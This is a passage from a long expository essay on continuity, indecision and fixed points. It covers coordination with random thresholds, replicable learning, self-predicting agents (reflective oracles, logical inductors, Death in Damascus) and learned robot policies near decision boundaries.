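But Taylor's claim was about every u, and it is correct. For any fixed threshold, some u makes the pair lose about half of what they could have had. With the random threshold, they lose no more than about 0.03 on average, whatever u is. This is because only a few values of R are bad for any given u, even though every value of R is bad for some u.

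The guarantee is useful when u may depend on the players' strategy. An adversary who overheard their plan and could set u would put it exactly at a fixed threshold, but couldn't do this if the threshold depended on a number the adversary hadn't seen. Another commenter concluded that R is useful because it is secret, and that anything the players share and an adversary can't see would work as well. This seems correct, and it also resolves a dispute in the comments about whether R must come after u. The players could draw R years earlier, as long as nothing that influences u also depends on R.

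Taylor's second reason for wanting the guarantee is that players may not have a prior they trust. She compares the random threshold to Quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly picking an item and dividing the rest into smaller and larger ones. Picking items to suit the lists one expects makes Quicksort faster if those expectations are accurate. Picking at random is simpler and works well on average for any list.

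### Two laboratories, one answer

Two laboratories that want to publish identical results are in a position similar to that of Taylor's players. Each draws its own sample from the same population, so their errors are independent. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* (Hopkins and Moran, 2025) reports that if the laboratories share no random numbers, no method for a non-trivial statistical task can guarantee that they agree more than half the time.

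The reason is again continuity. Suppose the population changes gradually until none of the answers that were acceptable at the start is still acceptable. If some answer had a probability above one half for every population along the way, it would have to be the same answer throughout, because the probabilities change continuously and two answers can't both have probabilities above one half. But no answer is acceptable at both ends. So for some population in between, no answer has a probability above one half, and two independent runs agree at most half the time.

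The limit is much lower for some tasks. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, considered a program that learns yes-or-no labels for 100 items from random examples. If the accuracy requirement is strict enough, no method can guarantee that some output will have a probability above 1%. They could, however, guarantee a short list that almost always contains the output. *The Price of List Replicability* (2026) contrasts this property, which depends only on the population, with agreement through a shared random seed. A short list does not help Taylor's players, who each already know that the other will choose X or Y.

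Shared random numbers help the laboratories as they help the players. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues introduced the approach in *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), and *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains how it works for estimating an average. The laboratories divide the number line into the same equal intervals, shifted by a shared random amount, and each reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its own estimate. Making disagreement ten times rarer requires estimates ten times closer together, which takes about a hundred times as many samples.

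The laboratories need very few random numbers. Hopkins and Moran prove that if a method without shared randomness gives the same answer with probability η, then about log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) shared coin tosses are enough to reduce the probability of disagreement to ρ. Their proof uses a randomly chosen threshold, as Taylor's does. In Taylor's game, seven tosses can select one of 128 thresholds spaced 0.0002 apart. At most one of these thresholds can fall between the two players' observations, so the players choose differently less than 1% of the time.

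*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) covers a more general problem, in which two parties sample from slightly different distributions and want the same result without communicating. It applies the solution to speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text for the larger model to check. With a fixed random seed, the final text is the same whichever draft model is used.

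Agents can't always share random numbers. Chase and colleagues mention programs that run in distant places and experiments whose random numbers nobody recorded. *Dicey Games* (2026) calls universal access to shared randomness "rarely realistic" and analyses games in which each player sees only some of the random sources. The difficulty is small for Taylor's players, who can talk beforehand and write down a list of random numbers, but greater for agents that have never been in contact.

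### When continuity selects the outcome

In economics, continuous choice can also determine which of several outcomes a group reaches. Morris and Yang (2021), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, study a large population of players who each decide whether to invest. In a simple case of their model, not investing pays 0 and investing pays θ − (1 − l), where θ describes the state of the economy and l is the share of players who invest.

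If θ is 0.3, a player who invests gains 0.3 when everyone else invests and loses 0.7 when nobody else does. So "everyone invests" and "nobody invests" are both equilibria, meaning no player can gain by changing her choice alone. The same is true whenever θ is between 0 and 1.

The players share a prior over θ and can buy information about it at a small cost. A player's information and decisions together determine a curve, which gives the probability of investing at each θ. Morris and Yang assume that a curve with a jump has infinite cost, because nobody can perfectly distinguish states that are arbitrarily close together. They also assume that shifting a curve sideways changes its cost only gradually. As the cost of information falls toward zero, only one equilibrium remains, and in this example the players invest when θ is above one half.

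To see why, suppose everyone's curve climbs from 0 to 1 close to some threshold ψ, and one player slides hers slightly to the left. She now invests in a few extra cases, all within the climb, where the share of others investing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That share averages one half, so the average payoff from each extra investment is about ψ − 1/2. Unless ψ is one half, she gains by sliding her curve one way or the other.

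If the curves jump, the share of others investing is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so nobody wants to deviate, wherever the threshold is. Morris and Yang prove that many equilibria return if the cost of a jump is low enough. They also show that the single equilibrium survives even when jumps are possible, provided that a jump costs more than it is worth, so that players choose continuous curves.

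The same calculation gives a threshold of u = 1 for Taylor's payoffs, which is also the best threshold for the pair. But the theorem doesn't cover her game, because it requires extreme states in which one option is best whatever the others do. Even at u = 2, a player whose partner chooses X should also choose X, so "always choose X" remains an equilibrium.

In both models the players choose independently once the state is fixed, but Morris and Yang ask which strategies self-interested players could settle on, while Taylor considers every strategy open to a team. Morris and Yang average over the prior when measuring how close a strategy is to a sharp threshold, so the range of states in which players are split has less effect on their measure as information becomes easier to acquire. Taylor's worst case lies inside that range, so both results can be true.

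Continuity may select a poor outcome. At θ = 0.3, everyone would gain 0.3 if all invested, but in the single remaining equilibrium almost nobody does. Goryunov and Rigos (2022), in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab*, tested the prediction with a two-player investment game. They made a small change in what participants saw to prompt either continuous or discontinuous strategies. Participants with continuous strategies behaved on average as the theory predicts, investing when it would pay against a partner equally likely to invest or not, but those with discontinuous strategies were on average closer to the equilibrium that pays both players most.

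## Agents that predict their own choices

The players in Taylor's game fail when they can't predict each other closely enough. An agent that predicts itself can instead fail because its prediction may change what it does.

Suppose a night guard wants to be unpredictable, even to herself. Each evening she estimates the probability p that she will check the back gate, then checks it if p is below one half and stays inside otherwise. This rule makes every estimate wrong. If p is below one half, she will certainly check the gate, so the correct estimate was 1. If p is one half or more, she certainly won't, so the correct estimate was 0.

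Let f(p) be the probability that the guard checks the gate when her estimate is p. A consistent prediction is a fixed point of f, a value for which f(p) = p. The guard's f equals 1 below one half and 0 at one half and above. Its graph jumps across the line where output equals input, so f has no fixed point.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the guard's rule continuous. She always checks the gate if her estimate p is 0.49 or less, never checks if it is 0.51 or more, and in between checks with probability 50 × (0.51 − p). At p = 0.5 this probability is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so "one half" is now a correct prediction. But when her estimate is correct, she is indecisive, as likely to check the gate as not.

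### Why a continuous rule has a consistent prediction

With a single probability, the proof is much like the one about the ass. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference is too, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to more dimensions. Any continuous function from a solid disc, ball or cube (including its boundary) to itself has a fixed point. A guard with three gates makes three estimates, which together form a point in a cube. If her chance of checking each gate depends continuously on all three estimates, at least one set of estimates matches the chances it produces. The theorem does not hold for a ring, because a rotation can move every point of the ring.

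Oskar Morgenstern and Karl Popper had doubted that anyone could publicly predict social events, because people react to what they read. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied by using Brouwer's theorem to prove that a correct public prediction can exist (Heitzig, 2026, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*).

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prediction. If the guard with the ramp starts at 0.501 and keeps replacing her estimate with f of that estimate, she gets 0.45, then 1, then 0, then 1 again, and never settles. If she instead moves only a hundredth of the way towards the new value each time, her distance from one half roughly halves with every revision.

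### Consistent predictions can be decisive

The guard ends up at one half because her rule is contrary as well as continuous. Suppose a second guard is more likely to check the gate the more she expects to, with f(p) = p² × (3 − 2p). This rule is smooth and has three fixed points, 0, one half and 1, of which 0 and 1 are decisive. If she starts with an estimate of 0.6, she reaches 0.998 after six revisions.

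She can still hesitate if she starts near one half. Each revision multiplies a small distance from one half by about 1.5, so from 0.500001 she needs 29 revisions to get past 0.6. If she starts ten times closer to one half, she needs five or six more. The logarithmic law of decision time therefore applies here too, with time measured in revisions instead of seconds.

A self-reinforcing guard can have a consistent prediction without continuity. If she checks exactly when her estimate is at least one half, her rule jumps, but 0 and 1 are both consistent predictions. A theorem of Knaster and Tarski implies that any rule f that maps probabilities to probabilities has a fixed point if f(p) never falls as p rises, however often f jumps. Continuity is therefore one way to guarantee a consistent prediction, and it matters most for agents that react against their own predictions.

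A different problem arises when several predictions are consistent. In an example of Heitzig's, a founder asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so it will affect her chances. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number correct, though 0.8 only precariously. If the oracle picks one, it makes a decision about the founder's future on grounds that weren't in her question. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has nothing to choose.

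### Keeping the jump but allowing every mixture

The contrary guard can also keep her jump if she may check with any probability from 0 to 1 when p is exactly one half. She always checks when p is below one half and never checks when p is above it. A vertical line now fills the gap in her graph, and the diagonal crosses it at a height of one half.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers rules of this kind, which give each input a set of permitted outputs. A fixed point is an input that belongs to its own set. The theorem guarantees one on the same solid shapes as Brouwer's if the rule meets three conditions:

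- Every input has at least one permitted output.
- If the rule permits two outputs for an input, it also permits every mixture of them.
- If a series of inputs approaches some value, and permitted outputs for those inputs approach some limit, the rule permits that limit at that value.

The last condition requires the guard's rule to permit both 1 and 0 at one half, because she certainly checks just below one half and certainly doesn't just above it. The condition on mixtures then requires the rule to permit every probability in between as well. If the rule permitted only 1 and 0 at one half, it would again have no fixed point.

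The guard's rule no longer determines what she does at one half, but consistency requires her to check with probability one half.

### Programs that ask about themselves

Computer programs that predict each other face the guard's problem. The obvious way to predict a program is to run it, but if two programs each run the other, neither ever finishes. Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails, one wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they don't. If both were deterministic and predicted each other perfectly, the loser could always have won by switching, so no pair of predictions would be consistent with both trying to win.

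Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an imaginary device that any program can query. A query consists of a program M, which must finish with certainty and output 0 or 1, and a probability p. M may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it obeys three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
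- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random, with any odds.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, the machine would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to return 1 for certain. That would make q equal to 1, which is a contradiction. If q were above one half, the same reasoning would make q equal to 0, which is also a contradiction. So q is one half, and the machine outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability.

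If the machine instead uses p = 0.3, the same reasoning shows that it must output 1 with probability 0.3. A machine that uses p = 0.5 and outputs the oracle's answer unchanged is like the self-reinforcing guard. The oracle can consistently always return 1, always return 0, or toss a fair coin.

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. It considers a list that gives the probability that the oracle returns 1 on each query and the probability that each program outputs 1. Applying the oracle's rules to the listed probabilities and moving each program forward one step turns any such list into a new one. Because the rules allow any answer in a tie, Kakutani's conditions hold, so some list reproduces itself.

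An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1)/2, and queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds one half. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and these are worth 1 and 0.75, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 with certainty and the agent takes the $20. The oracle's answer can be random only when the two actions have equal value.

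In Matching Pennies, two such agents each play heads with probability one half. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium may not be a good one. Separate queries get independent answers, so two agents at a tie randomise separately, which is why Taylor's players clash.

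The general existence proof doesn't show how to compute the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues give a method only for finite sets of queries whose programs make a limited number of calls to the oracle, all for queries in the set. The method turns the queries into a game and finds a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, build on a 2016 result that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. That means an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's probabilities, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. An arbiter with no deadline may also take arbitrarily long, but it signals when it has decided.

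Their paper uses these oracles to solve the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. Players in a long game can learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who believe everyone else's strategy comes from that class. Previously, researchers had found only small classes and had proved several impossibility results.

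The solution is the class of strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses. Wyeth and colleagues also prove that some limit-computable strategies work even when the players don't know which game they are playing. With these strategies, the probability that each player is within a given small margin of a best response approaches 1 over time in any computable game.

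A program can use the oracle to estimate its own probability of some output to any precision by bisection. It checks whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above a quarter or three quarters, depending on the first answer, and so on. If a query hits the exact value, the oracle answers randomly, but the search still converges to the right number. However, the program can't verify that the probability is exactly one half.

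### A market that sets a price on itself

Logical inductors use continuity in a different place. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is about how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Prices that change from day to day form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses.

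Traders see the day's prices before they trade, but the prices depend on what the traders will do. The algorithm therefore combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't profit. It adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. At a fixed point of this rule, the trader either doesn't trade, buys only at $1 or sells only at $0, none of which can earn anything.

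The definition admits only traders whose orders vary continuously with prices, because Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point. Suppose a trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The adjustment rule would send every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0. This is the contrary guard's rule, so no price would be stable. If the trader instead shifts smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises through 50 cents, the trader makes no trade at 50 cents, so that price is stable.

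The algorithm finds an approximate fixed point by brute-force search. On day n, it limits the combined trader's profit to 2^(−n) dollars, so the total never exceeds a dollar. *Logical Induction* also notes that traders could submit sets of acceptable trades that satisfy a condition like Kakutani's.

For each day n, take a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. The prices of these sentences approach p as n grows. Suppose p is 80 cents. If the price were repeatedly 75 cents, the sentences on those days would be true, and a trader could keep making 25 cents a share by buying. If it were repeatedly 85 cents, the sentences on those days would be false, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 85 cents each. Either would give a trader unlimited profits, so in the long run the price must stay close to 80 cents.

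However, each day's price is a definite number, so each sentence is either true or false, and anyone who later computes the price precisely enough can find out which. Efficient traders can't tell in advance because the price is too close to 80 cents.

Suppose the guard uses a logical inductor's price as her estimate and checks the gate exactly when the price is below 50 cents. Her rule is still discontinuous, and she acts decisively every night, even though the prediction hovers near one half. The machine that contradicts its oracle, by contrast, produces random output.

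Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that continuity is a general way for reasoners with limited deductive power to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. Their algorithm is a theoretical model that runs extremely slowly, and there is no computable bound on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident in the statements it can prove.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

An earlier result gives the same kind of self-knowledge without a market. It starts from Alfred Tarski's 1936 proof that an expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it isn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály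 Bárász. Such a language can still contain a function P that gives the probabilities of its own sentences.

The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the reflection principle that P satisfies. For any sentence φ and any numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In words, if a reasoner's probability for φ lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does.

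Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, it would lie strictly between 0.1 and 0.3. The reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) was above 0.3, so P(G) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3.

P(G) can be 0.3 only because the inequalities are strict. If the principle also held with "≤", the reasoner could set a and b both to 0.3 and be certain that P(G) was exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0. With strict inequalities, the reasoner can be certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not that it is 0.3. It assigns a probability of about 30% to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and about 70% to P(G) being slightly above.

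In the comments, one of the draft's contributors called this limitation modest, since programmers also avoid relying on exact comparisons of decimal numbers. The limitation also resembles one in computable analysis, where a program can approximate a real number to any precision but can't confirm that the number is exactly zero.

The proof uses Kakutani's theorem and gives no way to compute P. A consistent P can also lead to bad choices, as a reader showed in the comments. Suppose G is now the statement "P(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, while option B pays 5. A seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the reflection principle allows an agent to be almost certain that it will choose B and to believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then values A at less than 5, so it chooses B, as it predicted.

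### Death in Damascus

Decision theorists study a similar problem through an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book names the city where they will meet, based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. The more certain he becomes that he will be in one city, the better the other one looks.

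Suppose the prediction is right nine times out of ten, the man values survival at 100, and the journey costs him 8. Let p be his credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. He then thinks Death will be in Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, so going is worth 82 − 80p and staying is worth 10 + 80p. Leaving looks better by 82 to 10 when he is sure he will stay, but staying looks better by 90 to 2 when he is sure he will leave. The options are equal only at p = 0.45, where each is worth 46.

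Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), modelled deliberation as an agent repeatedly shifting credence towards the acts that currently look better. If these shifts depend continuously on the agent's current credences, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a deliberational equilibrium, a state in which the credences stop changing. Frank Arntzenius argued in *No Regrets* (2008) that rational deliberation should end in such a state. On this view, the man in Damascus should end with a credence of 0.45 that he will go to Aleppo.

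Critics object that this leaves him without an act, because he has to be in one city or the other tomorrow and a credence of 0.45 doesn't determine which. One reply is that both acts are equally good at equilibrium, so he can pick either, like a shopper facing a row of identical cans. But reaching for a can doesn't make it worse than the others, whereas if the man notices that he is packing for Aleppo, his credence in going there rises and staying looks better again. Picking solves his problem only if he stops deliberating before he takes that evidence into account.

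He could also toss a coin, provided that Death can't predict how it will land. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a related test from philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, in which an act ratifies itself if it is still best after the agent accounts for the evidence that he will perform it. In Matching Pennies between players who predict each other accurately, neither heads nor tails passes this test, but tossing a coin does. Tossing a coin also gives the man something to do, which a credence of 0.45 does not. The objection therefore seems right if deliberational equilibrium is meant as a complete guide to action. It is weaker if the theory only describes which beliefs about one's own acts are stable.

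### Can a space of agents contain every continuous policy?

Reflective oracles and logical inductors each allow a particular class of agents or traders. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether some space of agents X has a continuous map from agents to policies under which every continuous policy on X belongs to at least one agent. A policy on X assigns each agent in X a probability from 0 to 1, such as the probability of cooperating with that agent.

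Without continuity, this is impossible. If every policy belonged to some agent, one agent would cooperate with x exactly when x gives itself a probability of cooperation below one half. That agent would cooperate with itself exactly when it predicts that it probably won't, which is the guard's original problem. If policies must be continuous, no agent has to have that policy. An agent can still cooperate with x with probability 1 minus the probability x gives itself. Its probability p of cooperating with itself then satisfies p = 1 − p, so p is one half and there is no contradiction.

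Continuity therefore removes the obvious obstacle, but others remain. The post *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* announced a proof, using the standard axioms of set theory, that no such space exists. It also gave an example that almost works but uses two different notions of closeness on the same set. In this example, two agents may count as close when others respond to them but not when they themselves act.

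Garrabrant (2017) also asked whether there is a space of agents in which every continuous way of assigning policies gives at least one agent the policy it already has. Any space with this stronger property would also have the property in the original question, so the negative result rules it out too. Reflective oracles avoid the problem because they cover only the policies that programs can carry out.

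### Where the continuity comes from

As far as anyone knows, physics makes the ass's decision rule continuous, and the ass can't avoid this. In most of these models of self-prediction, the modeler imposes continuity, or Kakutani's version of it, to guarantee a fixed point. The contrary guard's original rule is discontinuous, but a computer can easily run it by comparing a stored estimate with 0.5 in a fixed number of steps. The program acts on time and does one thing or the other. Without continuity it loses only the guarantee of a correct self-prediction, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't imply that a self-predicting agent must miss a deadline.

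The argument about intermediate values also applies to the guard. If a continuous rule makes her certain to check at low estimates and certain not to at high ones, it must make her check with probability one half at some estimate in between. The ass rarely fails, because an ass placed at random is very unlikely to start near the midpoint, but the contrary guard checks with probability one half every night that her estimate is correct. Making her ramp a hundred times steeper doesn't change this, because it still crosses the diagonal at one half.

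The two kinds of balance also respond differently to a small push. The ass moves away from the midpoint faster the further it gets, so a small push sends it to a bale. The man in Damascus moves back towards a credence of 0.45 from either side, so a push only delays him. The logarithmic law applies to the ass and to the self-reinforcing guard near one half, but not to the man in Damascus.

Random error can sometimes make a self-predicting agent's behavior continuous even when her decision rule has a jump. Suppose the contrary guard keeps her original rule, which jumps at one half, but misreads her own estimate by a random amount uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01. If her estimate is 0.495, she reads a number below one half, and so checks the gate, with probability 0.75. For every estimate p between 0.49 and 0.51, her chance of checking is 50 × (0.51 − p), the same ramp that gave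 her a consistent prediction.

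## Learned policies near a decision boundary

Random misreading turned the guard's abrupt rule into a smooth one. Trained neural networks usually start by computing quantities that vary smoothly with the input, and a final step may then turn these into an abrupt choice.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, passes them through simple curves, and repeats this over many layers. Each of these operations is continuous, so the network's output is a continuous function of its inputs. In a network that steers a car, the output may be the steering angle. In a language model, it is a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

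How a learned policy can be indecisive near a decision boundary depends on how the program uses the policy's output. If the output is the action, the program takes intermediate actions. If the output sets the probabilities for a random choice, the program acts promptly but picks each of the two options with probability near one half. If the program takes the highest-scoring option, its choice jumps at the boundary, and this can be a true discontinuity because the computer is comparing stored numbers.

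Suppose d is the first option's score minus the second's. The standard formula gives the first option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If d rises from −0.02 to 0.02, this probability rises only from 0.495 to 0.505. A program that chooses at random with these probabilities behaves almost exactly as before, but one that always takes the higher-scoring option switches from the second to the first.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista et al., 2025) shows the same pattern in real language models. A language model's attention layers average over the earlier tokens, and the researchers multiplied each token's weight in that average by an adjustable "duration", normally 1, so that a token could count as less than a whole one. They asked Llama 3 how many fruits a sentence mentioned (the sentence was "apple" repeated four times). As they reduced the four tokens' durations,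 the model's answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1, and the probabilities shifted gradually from each answer to the next.

### One action and a whole course of action

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The action can change abruptly between two nearby states without making the agent end up in very different places. Suppose a car can only steer hard left or hard right, and its policy always steers towards the middle of the lane. The action jumps at the middle, but cars that start a centimetre to either side both end up in the middle. If the policy always steers away from the middle, they end up on opposite sides of the road.

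If the policy and the car's dynamics are both Lipschitz, the car's position at any later time depends continuously on where it started. Small differences in starting position may grow exponentially, as they do for Buridan's ass, but they can't become a jump within a fixed time.

Each car's path is continuous in time, whatever its policy, because a car can't jump from one position to another. The policy itself can still be discontinuous and send two neighbouring cars to opposite sides of an obstacle.

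### Obstacles that no continuous policy can get round

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards. The safe version also forbids certain states, such as those in which a car touches an obstacle. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that some tasks of this kind have no safe continuous policy. Their theorem shows that six conditions can't all hold:

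1. The policy is Lipschitz.
2. The dynamics are Lipschitz.
3. From every start, the agent stays in permitted states.
4. From every start, the agent is in the goal region at a fixed time T.
5. Any loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without leaving the permitted states.
6. The set of starts contains a loop that can't shrink in this way.

For example, suppose a robot can start anywhere on a ring around a pillar and must reach a charging mat beside the pillar within one minute and be on it when the minute ends. Imagine a robot at every point of the ring, all following the same continuous policy and able to pass through one another. Their positions form a closed loop at every moment. The loop starts around the pillar and can't end on the mat without crossing the pillar, so at least one robot hits the pillar. Lamport's argument about the aircraft and the balloon also relied on a loop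 that can't come free.

A second theorem covers tasks that a continuous policy can perform safely but not optimally. Suppose cars start along a line across a road with an obstacle in the middle, and each car's best route passes the obstacle on the side nearer to it. The starting line, the outermost route on each side and the finishing line form a loop around the obstacle. If the set of states and times that the best routes pass through contains a loop like this, which can't shrink to a point without touching the obstacle, no continuous policy can produce those routes. A continuous policy can still steer every car safely past on the left, but cars that start on the right must then make a long detour.

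According to the paper's abstract, any safe policy must be bifurcated whenever an obstacle leaves a hole in the permitted space, which is more than the theorems prove. If the starts lie along a line, always passing on the left is safe and continuous, so a hole alone doesn't force a policy to be bifurcated. The abstract's claim holds only if there are starts all around the obstacle, or if there is some other reason why no single side works for every start, as with Lamport's tree at the edge of the road.

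A continuous policy can keep the car safe if the car may stop in front of the obstacle for any length of time, as Lamport's driver did in front of the tree. But the policy then breaks the fourth condition, because from some starting points the car arrives after the fixed time T.

### Starting a centimetre to the left or right

Zou and colleagues tested policies on two simulated driving tasks. In one, the car had to go around a stationary obstacle and return to its line. In the other, a vehicle approached from the left at constant speed, and the car had to either speed up and go first or slow down and let the vehicle pass. They compared their method with two standard algorithms that learn continuous policies.

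In the first task, all the policies steered left from the left side of the road and right from the right side. Near the centre, the continuous policies chose the action in between and drove straight ahead. The researchers then started the car at −0.01, 0 and +0.01 metres from the centre line. Their bifurcated policy turned decisively to one side or the other, and a tiny change in the starting position was enough to switch the direction. The better of the two continuous policies adjusted its steering smoothly across the three starts and, as a result, violated the safety limits.

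That continuous policy had looked safe in ordinary evaluation, where it earned about as much reward as the bifurcated one. Random testing rarely found the dangerous starting positions because they differed by less than a centimetre or so. If the dangerous strip is one centimetre wide and the starts are spread evenly over three metres, there is about a 72% chance that a hundred random runs will all miss it.

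The team repeated the test with a real warehouse robot, which followed a straight line at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started near the centre. Under the bifurcated policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. Nobody can place a robot exactly on a centre line, so the range of starting positions that led to a collision must have been wide enough to find in practice. Learned policies therefore seem to have much gentler slopes than the ass's curve has after a minute.

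The researchers made the policy jump by having the network output several possible actions at once. It outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves), each with its own centre, spread and weight. In front of the obstacle, one curve may be centred on a left turn and another on a right turn. The car performs the action at the centre of the curve with the largest weight. The weights and centres vary continuously, but the steering jumps when a different curve's weight becomes the largest. The training method also limits how steeply the centres can change, so that the network learns separate left and right turns rather than a very steep but continuous change from one to the other.

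### What remains once the policy jumps

The jump removes the strip of starting positions from which a continuous policy drives straight ahead. But a sensor still has to turn the car's position into a stored number, so the digital scale's problem remains.

Sensor errors cause a more practical problem, because the policy chooses again many times a second. Suppose a car picks a side 20 times a second, and each choice moves it one centimetre to that side. Its position reading is off by up to 5 centimetres either way, with every error in that range equally likely. When the car is one centimetre left of centre, the reading puts it on the left 60% of the time, so it moves left by an average of 0.2 centimetres per choice. At two centimetres, the average is 0.4 centimetres. The car's average speed away from the centre is therefore proportional to its distance from the centre, which is the same equation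 as for Buridan's ass, even though the policy is discontinuous.

From the centre, this car needs nine choices on average, or 0.45 seconds, to get 5 centimetres away, where errors in its readings can no longer put it on the wrong side. With perfect readings it would need five choices. About once in 2,750 tries, it is still near the centre after two seconds, and no time limit is long enough for every try. A car that remembers which side it chose can avoid most of this indecision.

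### Why random noise leaves a bridge between left and right

Many robot policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right from the same spot, a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of their actions, which is to drive into the obstacle. Continuity doesn't cause this failure, because the average minimises squared error at each state separately, and a network that could represent a discontinuous policy would learn it too.

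Diffusion and flow policies avoid this averaging by starting from random noise. The network moves a randomly drawn point in small steps until it becomes an action or a short sequence of actions. In the same state, some draws lead to a left turn and others to a right turn.

For a given state, the policy maps noise to actions continuously, and the noise comes from a connected range. The argument about Buridan's ass therefore applies, with the noise as the input. If one draw of noise produces a left turn and another a right turn, gradually changing the first draw into the second must produce actions in between. These actions connect the two modes, or separate kinds of good action, and they have nonzero probability because every small region of the noise does.

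For a flow policy, a version of Branicky's bound limits how narrow the bridge can be. The point x moves according to

dx/dt = v(x, t)

where the network computes v, and t runs from 0 to 1 while the program generates the action. If v has Lipschitz constant L, two draws a distance d apart end at most d × e^L apart. Suppose D is the distance between the nearest acceptable left and right actions. The draws that land between them must then fill a gap at least D × e^(−L) wide. With one action coordinate, noise from a standard bell curve, D = 1 and an even split between left and right, the chance of landing in between is at least about 1 in 370 if L is 5, and 1 in 55,000 if L is 10. Training can narrow the bridge by making v steeper, but can't remove it.

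A policy with a bridge runs a small risk of indecision in every state where it might choose either option, whereas Buridan's ass is at risk only if it starts near the midpoint.

*ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a simulated agent that had to pass through one of four gaps in a wall. The agent learned from 50 demonstrations of each route, and averaging the routes would send it into the wall. After 20 passes through the training data, a flow policy almost always succeeded and used the four gaps about equally. Any bridges between routes were therefore rare in this test, though a few hundred runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in several thousand.

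Jia and colleagues propose a policy that outputs the action's rate of change and computes each action from the previous one. This makes the commands continuous in time but doesn't determine which way the robot should go. The basic policy averages the left and right routes and hits the obstacle. The researchers added a component that picks one of several Gaussian distributions at random, then samples a push from it to send the robot towards one route.

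Choosing a distribution is a discrete step, so there is no longer a single continuous map from noise to action. But a push drawn from far out in a Gaussian's tail could still point between two routes. Using the centre of the chosen distribution, as the bifurcated driving policy does, would prevent this.

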